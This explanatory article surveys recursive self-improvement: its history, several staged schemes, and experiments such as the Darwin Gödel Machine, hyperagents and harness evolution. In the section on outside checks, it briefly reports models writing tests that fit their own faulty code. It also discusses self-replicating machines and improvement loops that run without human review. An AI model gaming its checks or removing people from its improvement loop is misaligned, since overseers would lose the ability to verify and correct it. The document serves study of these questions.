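# Recursive self-improvement in steps: from learning machines to self-replicating systems

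## What is recursive self-improvement, and what are the four steps?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability, or its successor's, to get better, so that later gains come more easily. The idea belongs mainly to artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to AI systems helping to design better ones, which then help to design even better ones. It was a theoretical subject for about half a century, but AI companies now pursue it in practice. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that recent gains in programming, mathematics, research and tool use have made it plausible. Some accounts of machine autonomy place it within a longer, four-step progression in which a machine learns from its surroundings, extends its own hardware, exchanges knowledge with other machines, and finally builds copies of itself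 from local materials.

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, and later authors usually date it to 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument rests on the assumption that each better machine will be able to find the next improvement. Many people have since questioned that assumption, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky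 notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

Machines that build machines have a separate history. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes how the mathematician John von Neumann was struck in the late 1940s by the contrast between living things, which reproduce and seem to grow more complex without limit, and factories, which make products simpler than themselves. He looked for the level of complexity above which a machine could reproduce unaided, and his work appeared after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he also wanted the machines to do other work and their descendants to solve harder problems, which brings his project close to Good's.

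### Getting better, and getting better at improving

A system improves itself when it raises its own performance and keeps the gain. For example, a robot arm might lift goods out of bins in a warehouse. Each night, a learning program reviews the day's successful and failed grasps and adjusts the arm's control software. After a month, the arm drops fewer packages. The method of improving stays the same, so if the warehouse starts to stock an unfamiliar kind of object, such as soft bags, the arm needs as much practice as it needed for the last unfamiliar kind.

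Now suppose that another arm also revises its learning program. It compares several ways of choosing practice grasps and keeps whichever gives a reliable grip after the fewest attempts. This arm is changing its improvement procedure, the part of a system or organisation that proposes, tests and keeps changes, as distinct from the part that does the tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s and credits him with defining recursive self-improvement as an increase in the capacity to improve, beyond better performance at the task.

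An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose both arms need 1,000 attempts to master the first unfamiliar kind of object. The arm with the fixed learning program needs another 1,000 for each later kind, so it needs 10,000 attempts for ten kinds. If the arm that revises its learning program needs a fifth fewer attempts for each new kind (1,000, then 800, then 640), it needs about 4,460 for ten kinds, and its total never passes 5,000 however many kinds follow. An explosion of the sort Good had in mind needs a series like this one. The series is an idealisation, since no robot can master an object in a fraction of an attempt.

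Needing less work for later objects does not by itself prove that the learning program has improved, because those objects may be easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a stricter test. Let w(t) be the least work that version t of a system needs to make a further improvement of a given size. Version t+1 shows a recursive gain if version t helped to produce it and either w(t+1) < w(t) or version t+1 can make a larger improvement with the same work. An arm whose engineers install a better learning program fails the test, because the arm did not help to produce the change. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for gains that continue along a chain of versions, each helping to produce the next. He also proves that when work comes in whole steps and the size of the improvement and the information supplied stay fixed, a system that starts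 at w steps can reduce the work it needs at most w − 1 times. A longer chain requires larger improvements or more information.

All of this requires a way to decide which version is better. In the warehouse, a sensor can confirm that a package left the bin. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls any such mechanism an evaluator. It classes improvement against a fixed, external evaluator as "bounded self-refinement" and reserves the term recursive for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. This is stricter than Sunehag's test, which holds the evaluator constant. By Sunehag's definition, the arm that revises its learning program could qualify even if the sensor stayed the same.

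### How a present-day model works

The warehouse arm does both the work and the learning, but most current AI systems separate the two. These systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the network score candidates for the next token, and compares the scores with the actual next token. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct token would have scored higher, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

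Developers usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming exercises, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Both stages run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, which developers link by the thousand in data centres. A large training run can occupy them for months. Other companies make the chips, in factories that take years to build. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives making better AI chips as an example of physical work that nobody can speed up at will.

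The finished weights are stored in a file. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, though running a model that size takes far more powerful equipment. To deploy the model, a company loads the file onto chips and runs the model on users' requests. Many copies can run at once. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so whatever the model works out during a conversation is lost unless a program saves it. Some systems do update their weights during deployment, for example through test-time training, but a deployed model normally does not learn from its users until the developer trains it again.

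On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The program shows the model the state of a task, carries out the action the model selects (such as running code or searching a database), feeds back the result, and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Chen and colleagues call everything around the model the harness. It includes the standing instructions, tools, stored notes and the code that connects them, and an agent with the right permissions can edit it.

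An AI system can improve through new weights or a better harness. Users can also get better answers by letting the same model compute for longer, but as Sunehag points out, this doesn't change the system itself. Larger changes generally come with a successor, which is a new model from a new training run.

### What counts as the "self"

Laboratories build successor models by repeating a cycle of experiments and training. Researchers and agents suggest changes to the training data, the code or the design of the network, test them on small models, and put the most promising ones into the next large training run. This cycle is the laboratory's improvement procedure, and each finished model can help carry it out. The word "self" may instead suggest a single program that rewrites its own code. Theorists have described such programs. For example, the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen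 Schmidhuber may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of an entire research and development system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computers and methods of evaluation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), the process can likewise involve agents, people, evaluators and computers without any one AI rewriting itself. Recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is hardly new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

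Loop closure is the share of the cycle that runs without people. Chen and colleagues distinguish three grades. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes with no human review. Closure and recursion are separate properties, and a system can have one without the other. The arm that adjusts its grip every night with nobody watching has a closed loop but no recursion, because its learning program never changes. A laboratory whose staff approve every change may have little closure and still find each successor easier to build. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws a similar line between autonomy, which concerns who selects and carries out revisions, and effectiveness, which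 concerns what the revisions achieve.

Much public disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived comes from treating these as the same thing. The AI company Anthropic requires full closure. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines the term as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that the field has not reached that point. The Los Angeles Times article reports that other companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models. Conitzer encountered the same problem at a safety workshop in October 2026, where participants asked whether the term still applies if people do some of the steps, keep supplying hardware or approve each proposal. One company may therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun while a rival says it is years away, even if their laboratories are at much the same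 stage.

Loop closure, even when measured accurately, doesn't show how much improvement reaches the next system. Burtsev uses a separate measure, operational closure, for the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing and integration and is passed on. A laboratory full of people can score higher on this measure than a fully automatic workflow if the people check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently and the workflow's results keep failing their tests.

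Whether improvement is getting harder also depends on what we count. Sunehag places researchers and agents inside the same system but counts human effort and machine computation separately, since one can rise while the other falls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million chip-hours, and that the next comparable one takes 500 hours and three million chip-hours. Improvement has become easier in terms of human effort but three times as hard in terms of computation. The second improvement will still arrive sooner if the project was limited by researchers' time and there are enough chips.

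### The four steps

The four steps describe what a machine can do for itself, whereas loop closure describes who does the work of improvement. The steps begin with a machine that people have built, equipped and programmed. The warehouse arm is again the example.

Learning from the environment lets a machine cope with situations that nobody programmed it for. The arm fails to lift a soft bag, practises, and from then on can lift soft bags. The change must last; for a language model, that would mean new weights or saved notes that later runs use. People still provide the body, the power, the learning program and the measure of success. Practice also cannot overcome the limits of the arm's equipment, so a two-fingered gripper may never hold a sheet of glass.

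A machine that can extend its own hardware can remove limits of that kind. It identifies what it lacks, obtains or makes the part, installs it and learns to use it. The arm might fit itself with a suction cup or another camera. For an AI program, the equivalent is getting more chips or helping to design better ones. The machine still depends on people for components and the industry behind them, because it can attach a motor or a processor but cannot manufacture either.

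A machine that communicates with others can benefit from experience it never had. Once one arm has learned to lift soft bags, it can send the adjusted control software to every similar arm in the company, so the others don't have to practice. Machines can also divide a problem among themselves and combine the results. They still depend on people to maintain the network and, above all, to build the other machines, so people decide how many machines there are.

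Reproduction from local resources removes that last restriction, so the number of machines can grow without anyone ordering more. Self-replication means making a working copy that can make further copies. A program does this by copying its files to another computer and starting them there, so it relies on a computer that people have already built. A robot would have to turn ore, scrap or other nearby material into frames, motors and circuits, and assemble them into a robot that can do the same. It would need people to supply whatever it couldn't make, most likely advanced chips.

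None of the four steps is recursive in itself. A thousand perfect copies of the warehouse arm can do more work than the original, but each grips no better. The steps contribute to recursive self-improvement when their products are used in the improvement procedure, for instance when additional chips run more experiments or when the copies work on better learning programs. Conitzer imagines one possible outcome of this sort, in which AI systems control robot factories and perhaps build new ones. Published schemes use different categories. The closest match, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), ranks adaptable systems below cooperative ones and puts systems that modify or replicate themselves at the top.

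## Which staged schemes have been proposed, and how do they differ?

Researchers have proposed many scales for self-improving machines, but they disagree about what should increase from one level to the next. Some scales rank a system by which part of itself it changes, others by how much of the work it does without people. A few include whether the system can design or build its own hardware. Most recent scales cover only the first of the four steps, learning from the environment.

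### Levels based on what the system changes

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels. The lowest is self-modification, in which a program rewrites its own code without getting any better. Some computer viruses do this so that detection software won't recognize them. The next level is weak self-improvement, in which the basic method stays the same. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best on a fixed measure and produces variations on them. The highest level is recursive, or strong, self-improvement. Yampolskiy argued that only this kind could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so repeatedly.

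A program can improve itself repeatedly without reaching the highest level. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, then stop improving after a few more. He expected weak self-improvement to have diminishing returns, whereas a truly recursive system would in theory keep making larger improvements. In 2015 he knew of no such system and considered even the possibility of one unproven. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* applies the same three levels and concludes that, as of July 2026, no deployed system had convincingly reached the highest.

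Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory or a faster processor as recursive, because almost any system performs better with them. To qualify, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. By this rule, an AI that orders more chips for its laboratory is not improving recursively, even if the laboratory uses them to run more experiments. Ordering chips also fails Sunehag's test, because extra chips let the laboratory do more work each day but do not reduce the work that each improvement takes.

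In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed six levels at which an AI could improve, from its hardware through its learning and code to the resources it acquires. A system can improve at several levels at once. They argued that returns diminish at each level, but that small gains at different levels could still combine into mild superintelligence without any recursion. For example, if each level gave a single gain of 50% and the gains multiplied, the system would become about eleven times better. It would then stop improving, because these gains don't make further gains easier to find.

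*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) focuses more on whether a change lasts. It separates local improvement, which ends with the episode (a chatbot corrects an answer and then loses the correction), from persistent adaptation, which carries the change into later interactions. The third category, recursive development, covers changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. A large jump in performance alone does not count as recursive development.

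### Levels based on who runs the improvement

Another group of schemes ranks systems by something close to loop closure. Yi Duan and colleagues at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions proposed one in the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*, released in September 2026. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five levels in plain terms. At level 1, a system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At level 2 it chooses how to upgrade itself, and at level 3 it works out what new information or experience it needs. At level 4 it adapts to changes after deployment, and at level 5 it persistently refines the methods used to improve AI. The warehouse arm with the fixed learning program is at level 1. To reach level 3, it might have to notice that it keeps dropping soft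 bags and arrange to practise with them.

Duan and colleagues split level 5 in two because a system can change its improvement method without making it better. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, a system reaches "structural" level 5 when later rounds inherit and use a mechanism that it has changed. It reaches "effective" level 5 only if the change also leads to better successors, assessed independently and under comparable budgets. An arm that replaced its learning program with a worse one and kept using it could still reach structural level 5. Duan and colleagues leave open whether gains can accumulate reliably over many generations. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that developers also need to establish how reliably their selection process identifies improvements, since it may mistake a worse successor for a better one.

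Duan and colleagues give no timetable. According to CNA, they see a relatively clear path through the levels in software engineering but expect more difficulty in robotics and scientific discovery. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science covered it in *Could AI ever build itself?* Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Her point applies to most such scales, because a laboratory can hand over one part of the work years before another.

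Anthropic describes a continuum in which it gradually hands over coding to AI. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the rest of the continuum, agents now delegate work to other agents, and full loop closure is at the far end.

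*AI4AI Survey* (2026), which draws on hundreds of studies, finds that AI systems increasingly excel at planning, coding, experimentation and repair, while people still largely determine the goals and what counts as progress. It also finds that strong performance on the separate parts of the job rarely leads to reliable improvement across the whole process. Rating a system with a single level of autonomy would hide both findings.

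*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines levels from 0 to 5 for scientific research in general, based on how people and the AI system divide the work. At level 3, the system selects and runs experiments and updates a model with the results, but people set the question and the range of experiments it may try. At level 4, it also generates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, while people still choose the broad field, the high-level goals, the resources and the ethical limits.

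### Levels for robots

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale for robots, from L0 to L5. Testing an improvement is harder on a robot than on a program, because a failed trial can damage the hardware or injure someone, and nobody can restore a room the way they can restore a file. The paper distinguishes a robot's improvement procedure from its task-execution system, the models and harness the robot uses to do its work. The improvement procedure can also change itself.

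A robot is at L0 if it makes no lasting changes to itself, or if its lasting changes depend on people who intervene or label data while it improves. The next four levels differ in what the robot changes and whether it improves on one task or across tasks. At L1, it changes its task-execution system but not its improvement procedure, and gets better at the same task. At L2, it changes both and still gets better at that task. L3 is like L1, and L4 is like L2, except that the robot improves across tasks. At each of these four levels, the final robot must score higher than the initial one on tasks that it could not read, train on or alter.

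A system's level depends partly on what counts as a different task. Zhou and colleagues define a task by the sequence of skills it requires. Grasping a cup from a table and grasping one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, because only the cup's position differs. Taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot must also open the door. By this definition, boxes and soft bags would probably count as one task for the warehouse arm, since the arm only has to grasp and lift them. The arm with the fixed learning program would then be at L1, and the arm that revises its learning program at L2, however many kinds of package they learn to handle.

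Some results that look general are narrow on this definition. Zhou and colleagues examined the tests used for seven systems and found that five did not establish improvement across tasks. One of the five, Eureka, writes the code that scores a robot's attempts during training. It covers 29 tasks, but it optimises the scoring for each task separately and tests the result on that same task. By contrast, ASPIRE builds a library from short simulated tasks and applies it, without further practice, to longer tasks that combine the same skills in new sequences. Zhou and colleagues accept that as a test across tasks.

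L5 adds a controlled comparison of improvement procedures to the requirements of L4. Two copies of a robot start with the same abilities, experience and budget. One improves under the old procedure, Φₖ₋₁, and the other under the revised procedure, Φₖ, where k is the number of rounds of improvement the procedure has been through. The revised procedure passes if J(Φₖ) > J(Φₖ₋₁), where J(Φ) is the score of the robot that procedure Φ produces and the gain is measured across tasks. Each later revision must pass as well. The changes that produce the gain must also depend on what happened when the robot acted, in the real world or in a physics simulator.

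A robot's ordinary progress cannot show whether revising its improvement procedure helped. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 60% of attempts, then 70% after one round of improvement and 85% after a second round with a revised procedure. The second gain is larger, but the robot also had more experience to draw on in that round. To test whether the revision helped, an evaluator would have to start again from the 70% robot and use the old procedure. If the robot still reached 85%, the revision contributed nothing.

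Zhou and colleagues found substantial progress in self-improvement among robots, but none of the systems they surveyed demonstrated physical recursive self-improvement as they define it. Their review covers published evidence, so it does not rule out that some robot has become better at improving. But few research teams have let a system change its improvement procedure, and fewer have shown that the change led to better improvements afterwards.

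Two other reviews of October 2026 propose similar tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades evidence on four levels: adaptation within a task (L0), a lasting gain in capability (L1), an inherited change to the improvement process (L2), and a verified gain in the ability to improve (L3). The numbers do not match those of Zhou and colleagues, whose L3 robots have an improvement procedure that never changes.

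*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control to test whether the knowledge a robot acquired caused the later gain. The control runs the improvement procedure once with that knowledge and once without it, using matched learners and budgets. If both runs do equally well, the gain must have come from something else, such as a good original design. Without this comparison, a robot that has all the machinery for changing its improvement procedure shows only that recursion could happen.

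### Hardware and reproduction

Even the scale for robots, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, leaves out the robot's body. In their framework, a robot passes on its model weights, harness, improvement procedure and stored experience from one generation to the next, so it could reach L5 with the same two-fingered gripper it had at L0. The five levels of Duan and colleagues also concern control over training and adaptation, and a system could move up them without making or installing any components.

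Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. This condition is stricter than any of the definitions above. A better learning program can make later improvements easier even if the chips stay the same. But Bentley's objection does weaken the idea of a "last AI built by humans", because a program that designs its successors still needs people to build and run the data centres.

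In the 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposed three stages that cover hardware as well as software. Life 1.0, which includes bacteria, gets both its hardware (its body) and its software (the information that governs its behaviour) from evolution. Life 2.0, which includes people, still gets its body from evolution but designs much of its software by learning. Life 3.0 would design both. Tegmark counts the ability to replicate as part of the definition of life, so reproduction is present from the first stage. In the four steps, reproduction comes last, which makes more sense for machines because people can build a robot that learns but can't copy itself.

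*From AGI to ASI* describes three kinds of recursion, which can operate together. "Genetic" recursion works through code and blueprints, which can include designs for chips, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. This category is very broad, since software, chip technology and chip production can each feed back at a different speed. Data-driven recursion works through the data that AI systems learn from. Multi-agent recursion comes from division of labour and specialisation among many systems, and including it makes the paper's scheme one of the few with a clear place for communication between machines. The scheme has no separate category for reproduction from local materials.

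*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* comes closer to the four steps because a system at each of its upper levels keeps the abilities of the level below. In this scheme, cooperation means that a system can change how it interacts with its surroundings with help from people or other AI systems, for example by adding an input channel. A system reaches the highest level, "autopoietic" (self-producing), if it can either modify or replicate itself, so a program that edits its own structure qualifies without making a copy. Hardware extension would also fall at this level, above cooperation, whereas the four steps place it below cooperation.

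The four-step sequence draws on several traditions. Learning from the environment comes from machine learning, communication between machines from research on multi-agent systems, and reproduction from von Neumann's work on automata. Schemes such as Tegmark's and Turchin and Denkenberger's include the possibility that a machine could extend its own hardware, usually as one of several forms of improvement.

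| Scheme | Levels or kinds | What rises | Which of the four steps it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Modification, weak improvement, recursive improvement | What is changed: from the look of the code to the ability to improve | Learning; hardware only if the system engineers a better kind |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Six, from hardware to resource acquisition | Nothing in a fixed order; gains at different levels combine | Mainly learning and hardware |
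| Tegmark | Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | Physical independence: control over software, then over hardware too | Learning and hardware; reproduction is present from the start |
| Duan and colleagues | Five, from carrying out set procedures to refining them | Autonomy in the improvement process | Learning |
| Zhou and colleagues | L0 to L5 | What is changed, how widely the gain applies and, at L5, the strength of the evidence | Learning |
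| *From AGI to ASI* | Genetic, data-driven and multi-agent recursion | Nothing; the three kinds can operate together | Learning, hardware design and communication |
| *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | Six, from deterministic to autopoietic | Autonomy, as the system gains further abilities | Learning, communication and reproduction; hardware is not separate |

### One ladder or several?

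Numbered levels encourage people to compare systems that may differ in more than one respect. Zhou and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' warning against combining independent dimensions into a single autonomy ladder. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* similarly states that its three dimensions of self-improvement do not have to increase together, and that a higher value on any of them does not mean greater intelligence.

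Zhou and colleagues' own scale has this difficulty. They treat what a robot changes and how far its gains extend as independent questions, then number the four combinations from L1 to L4. A robot that finds a better way to learn one task is at L2, while a robot whose learning program is fixed but whose gains carry over to other tasks is at L3. The L3 robot may well be more useful, but it is no closer to recursive self-improvement, because its improvement procedure never changes.

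Chen and colleagues avoid the problem with a grid. One axis shows the kind of improvement (self-evolution, self-training, self-evaluation or automated research) and the other shows the degree of loop closure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, by contrast, argues that the field should describe progress with one autonomy framework instead of several overlapping ones. That framework measures only the degree of human intervention, and the paper states that its levels are not by themselves a measure of intelligence or scientific merit. A single autonomy scale is therefore compatible with the warning from Wu and colleagues, as long as nobody uses it to measure other things.

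How the warehouse arm that revises its own learning program is classified depends on the scale. *Evolutionary Safety* would class this as recursive development, because the arm's later learning follows the revised program. Yampolskiy would probably class it as weak self-improvement, where he puts programs that pick the best learning method for a problem, because one component optimises a separate one. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, the arm is an L2 robot. If it then bought a suction cup and fitted it to its own wrist, its position would not change on any of these scales, even though it could now lift a sheet of glass.

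## Can machines learn from their surroundings and keep what they learn?

Machines can already learn from their surroundings and keep what they learn, most reliably when a program can check the results. There is less evidence that they become better at learning, and nearly all of it comes from software agents. Learning is harder for robots because they have worse information, their trials are slower and their equipment breaks.

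### Three kinds of learning

Researchers use "learning" for three different changes. The first is adapting within one task, as when the warehouse arm loses its grip on a bag and succeeds from another angle, but starts the next bag at the old angle. The second is keeping the improvement for later bags. The third is changing how the arm learns, for example by deliberately practising with slippery objects because its records contain few slips.

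*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* expresses the difference in two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is what the robot has learned so far, D is its new experience, and φ is its improvement procedure. The update U turns experience into ability, and R revises the procedure. In ordinary learning φ never changes, but in a recursive process the next update uses the revised φ.

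Whether a system keeps what it learns depends on when the test resets it. An agent may carry notes from one attempt to the next but lose them when a new task begins. For language models, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time learning, which changes the weights, prompts or stored memory, from test-time scaling, which only uses more computation on an answer. A model might combine the two by answering a question fifty times, taking the most common answer as correct, and training on it.

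### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof that a change to itself will be beneficial. Nobody can produce such a proof for most changes to a real AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system improves a coding agent by rewriting its harness, while the weights of the agent's language model stay fixed.

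The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, a selection program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring, though every agent has some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if the agent can still edit code. It may test the strongest agents on a larger set. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

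Keeping weaker agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on the current top scorer might have abandoned that line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are of historical interest, because they came from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Part of the gain was specific to the tasks used in the search, since the final score was higher, at 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided it. But much of the gain carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench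 scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

The agents gave themselves better editing tools, such as one that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best, which raises the score partly by using more computation.

In a control experiment where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. This suggests that later agents were better at making improvements, although the experiment did not measure the work each improvement took, as Sunehag's test requires. The result also depends on the fact that editing one's own code is a coding task. Learning to write better poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

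Several other agents follow a similar idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent modifies its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a job. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants.

### What hyperagents can change

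In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hand-written step that the agents cannot edit turns past results into an instruction about what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the tasks and another modifies the whole program, including itself. In the main experiments, the model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

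Hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine on the Polyglot programming benchmark, but had an advantage outside programming. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, hyperagents reached 71%, while the original system scored 0%. The starting hyperagent had also scored 0%, but only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. A version of the original system that researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from 71%.

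Zhang and colleagues also tested the improvement procedure directly. They took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot training, froze the modifying part, and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent for the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents it produced improved from 0% to 63%, while an unpractised modifying part typically achieved no gain. Transferring only the practised modifying part gave 62%, and transferring only the task-solving part gave 10%, so nearly all the benefit came from a better way of improving agents. For example, the hyperagents had started to log scores across versions and write notes on which changes had failed.

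This is some of the clearest evidence that a program can learn to improve, but the advantage may be only a head start. Hyperagents without earlier practice reached 61% when they could revise their own improvement procedure for 200 rounds. Those with practice reached 64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

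### Better code or more attempts?

An agent that tries many versions of its harness also makes many attempts at the tasks, and more attempts alone will solve more of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, separated the effect of changing the harness from the effect of extra attempts by allowing each method five attempts per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and averaged the results over three models.

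| Method | Success without test results (%) | Success with test results, in any of five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Evolving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Revising the harness separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

With a single attempt, the starting harness scored about 68%. When the agent had only its own judgement to guide it, evolving one harness for all tasks therefore did slightly worse than leaving the harness unchanged. When the agent also had test results, evolving the harness helped, but trying the tasks again helped more. Wang and colleagues then evolved a harness on 45 tasks and tested it on 34 others. The average score was 63.2% both before and after, so the changes had not made the agent better at terminal work in general.

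The experiment tested one evolution method for five rounds on a benchmark where agents already did well, so longer searches might still succeed. In unfamiliar video games, which give detailed feedback over thousands of moves, changing the harness clearly beat revising the solution. On ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, one model's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 as the agent wrote tools for comparing frames and marking routes. But the agent adapted its harness to each game separately, so these scores do not show that what it learned in one game helped in the next.

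Results from other studies of harness evolution are just as mixed. In *HarnessPro* (2026), one configuration went from 74.6% to 80.8% on test tasks over three rounds while the cost per task fell from $0.91 to $0.72. Extra attempts could not produce that saving. But *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) reports that two established methods produced harnesses that scored lower than the ones they started from in half of 24 pairings of harness and benchmark. In *HELIX* (2026), only two of 64 evolved harnesses beat the original, and 23 solved no tasks.

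Because so many proposed edits are bad, most of the work is selecting the good ones. In the experiments of *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), analysing failures and proposing edits cost $256, while running the agent to test its performance cost $3,667.

### Why an outside check matters

The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues finds that improvement throughout the field is limited by how well results can be checked. It works best in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and stalls where no check outside the model can separate good answers from bad ones. In nearly all the papers, systems judge each change by an automatic signal and people audit the outcome. Fully closed loops, which run without people, are rare in every category and rarest in automated research. On one benchmark, reusable written instructions raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points when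 people wrote them, but produced no measurable gain when language models wrote them. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced loops inside companies.

A proof checker applies fixed rules to every step, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so neither verdict depends on how convincing the answer looks. But when a model grades its own answers, the misconceptions behind a wrong answer also affect the grade. If it has learned that 7 × 8 is 54, it will write 54, mark it correct and, if it then trains on its own marks, become more likely to repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues describe real cases of this. Models that write both a program and its tests tend to produce tests that fit their faulty code, and image-reading models rewarded for consistency with their own outputs can start to neglect the image.

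An outside check can still miss things, since tests cover only some of what a program should do and a proof checker does not assess whether a theorem was worth proving. Training can also fail when the check is sound. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a coding model learned from real test results, improved for a while, and then collapsed, in some runs to a success rate near zero. Some researchers let the evaluator improve along with the agent, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, so that the agent does not outgrow its tests. The new tests then have to be checked in some other way.

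### Do closed loops degrade?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a model cannot improve indefinitely by learning from its own output. They first made the argument in January 2026 and narrowed it in a revision. In the revised version, a successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output becomes a copy if training is perfect. If training is imperfect, the successor differs from its predecessor, but nothing in the process ensures that it is better.

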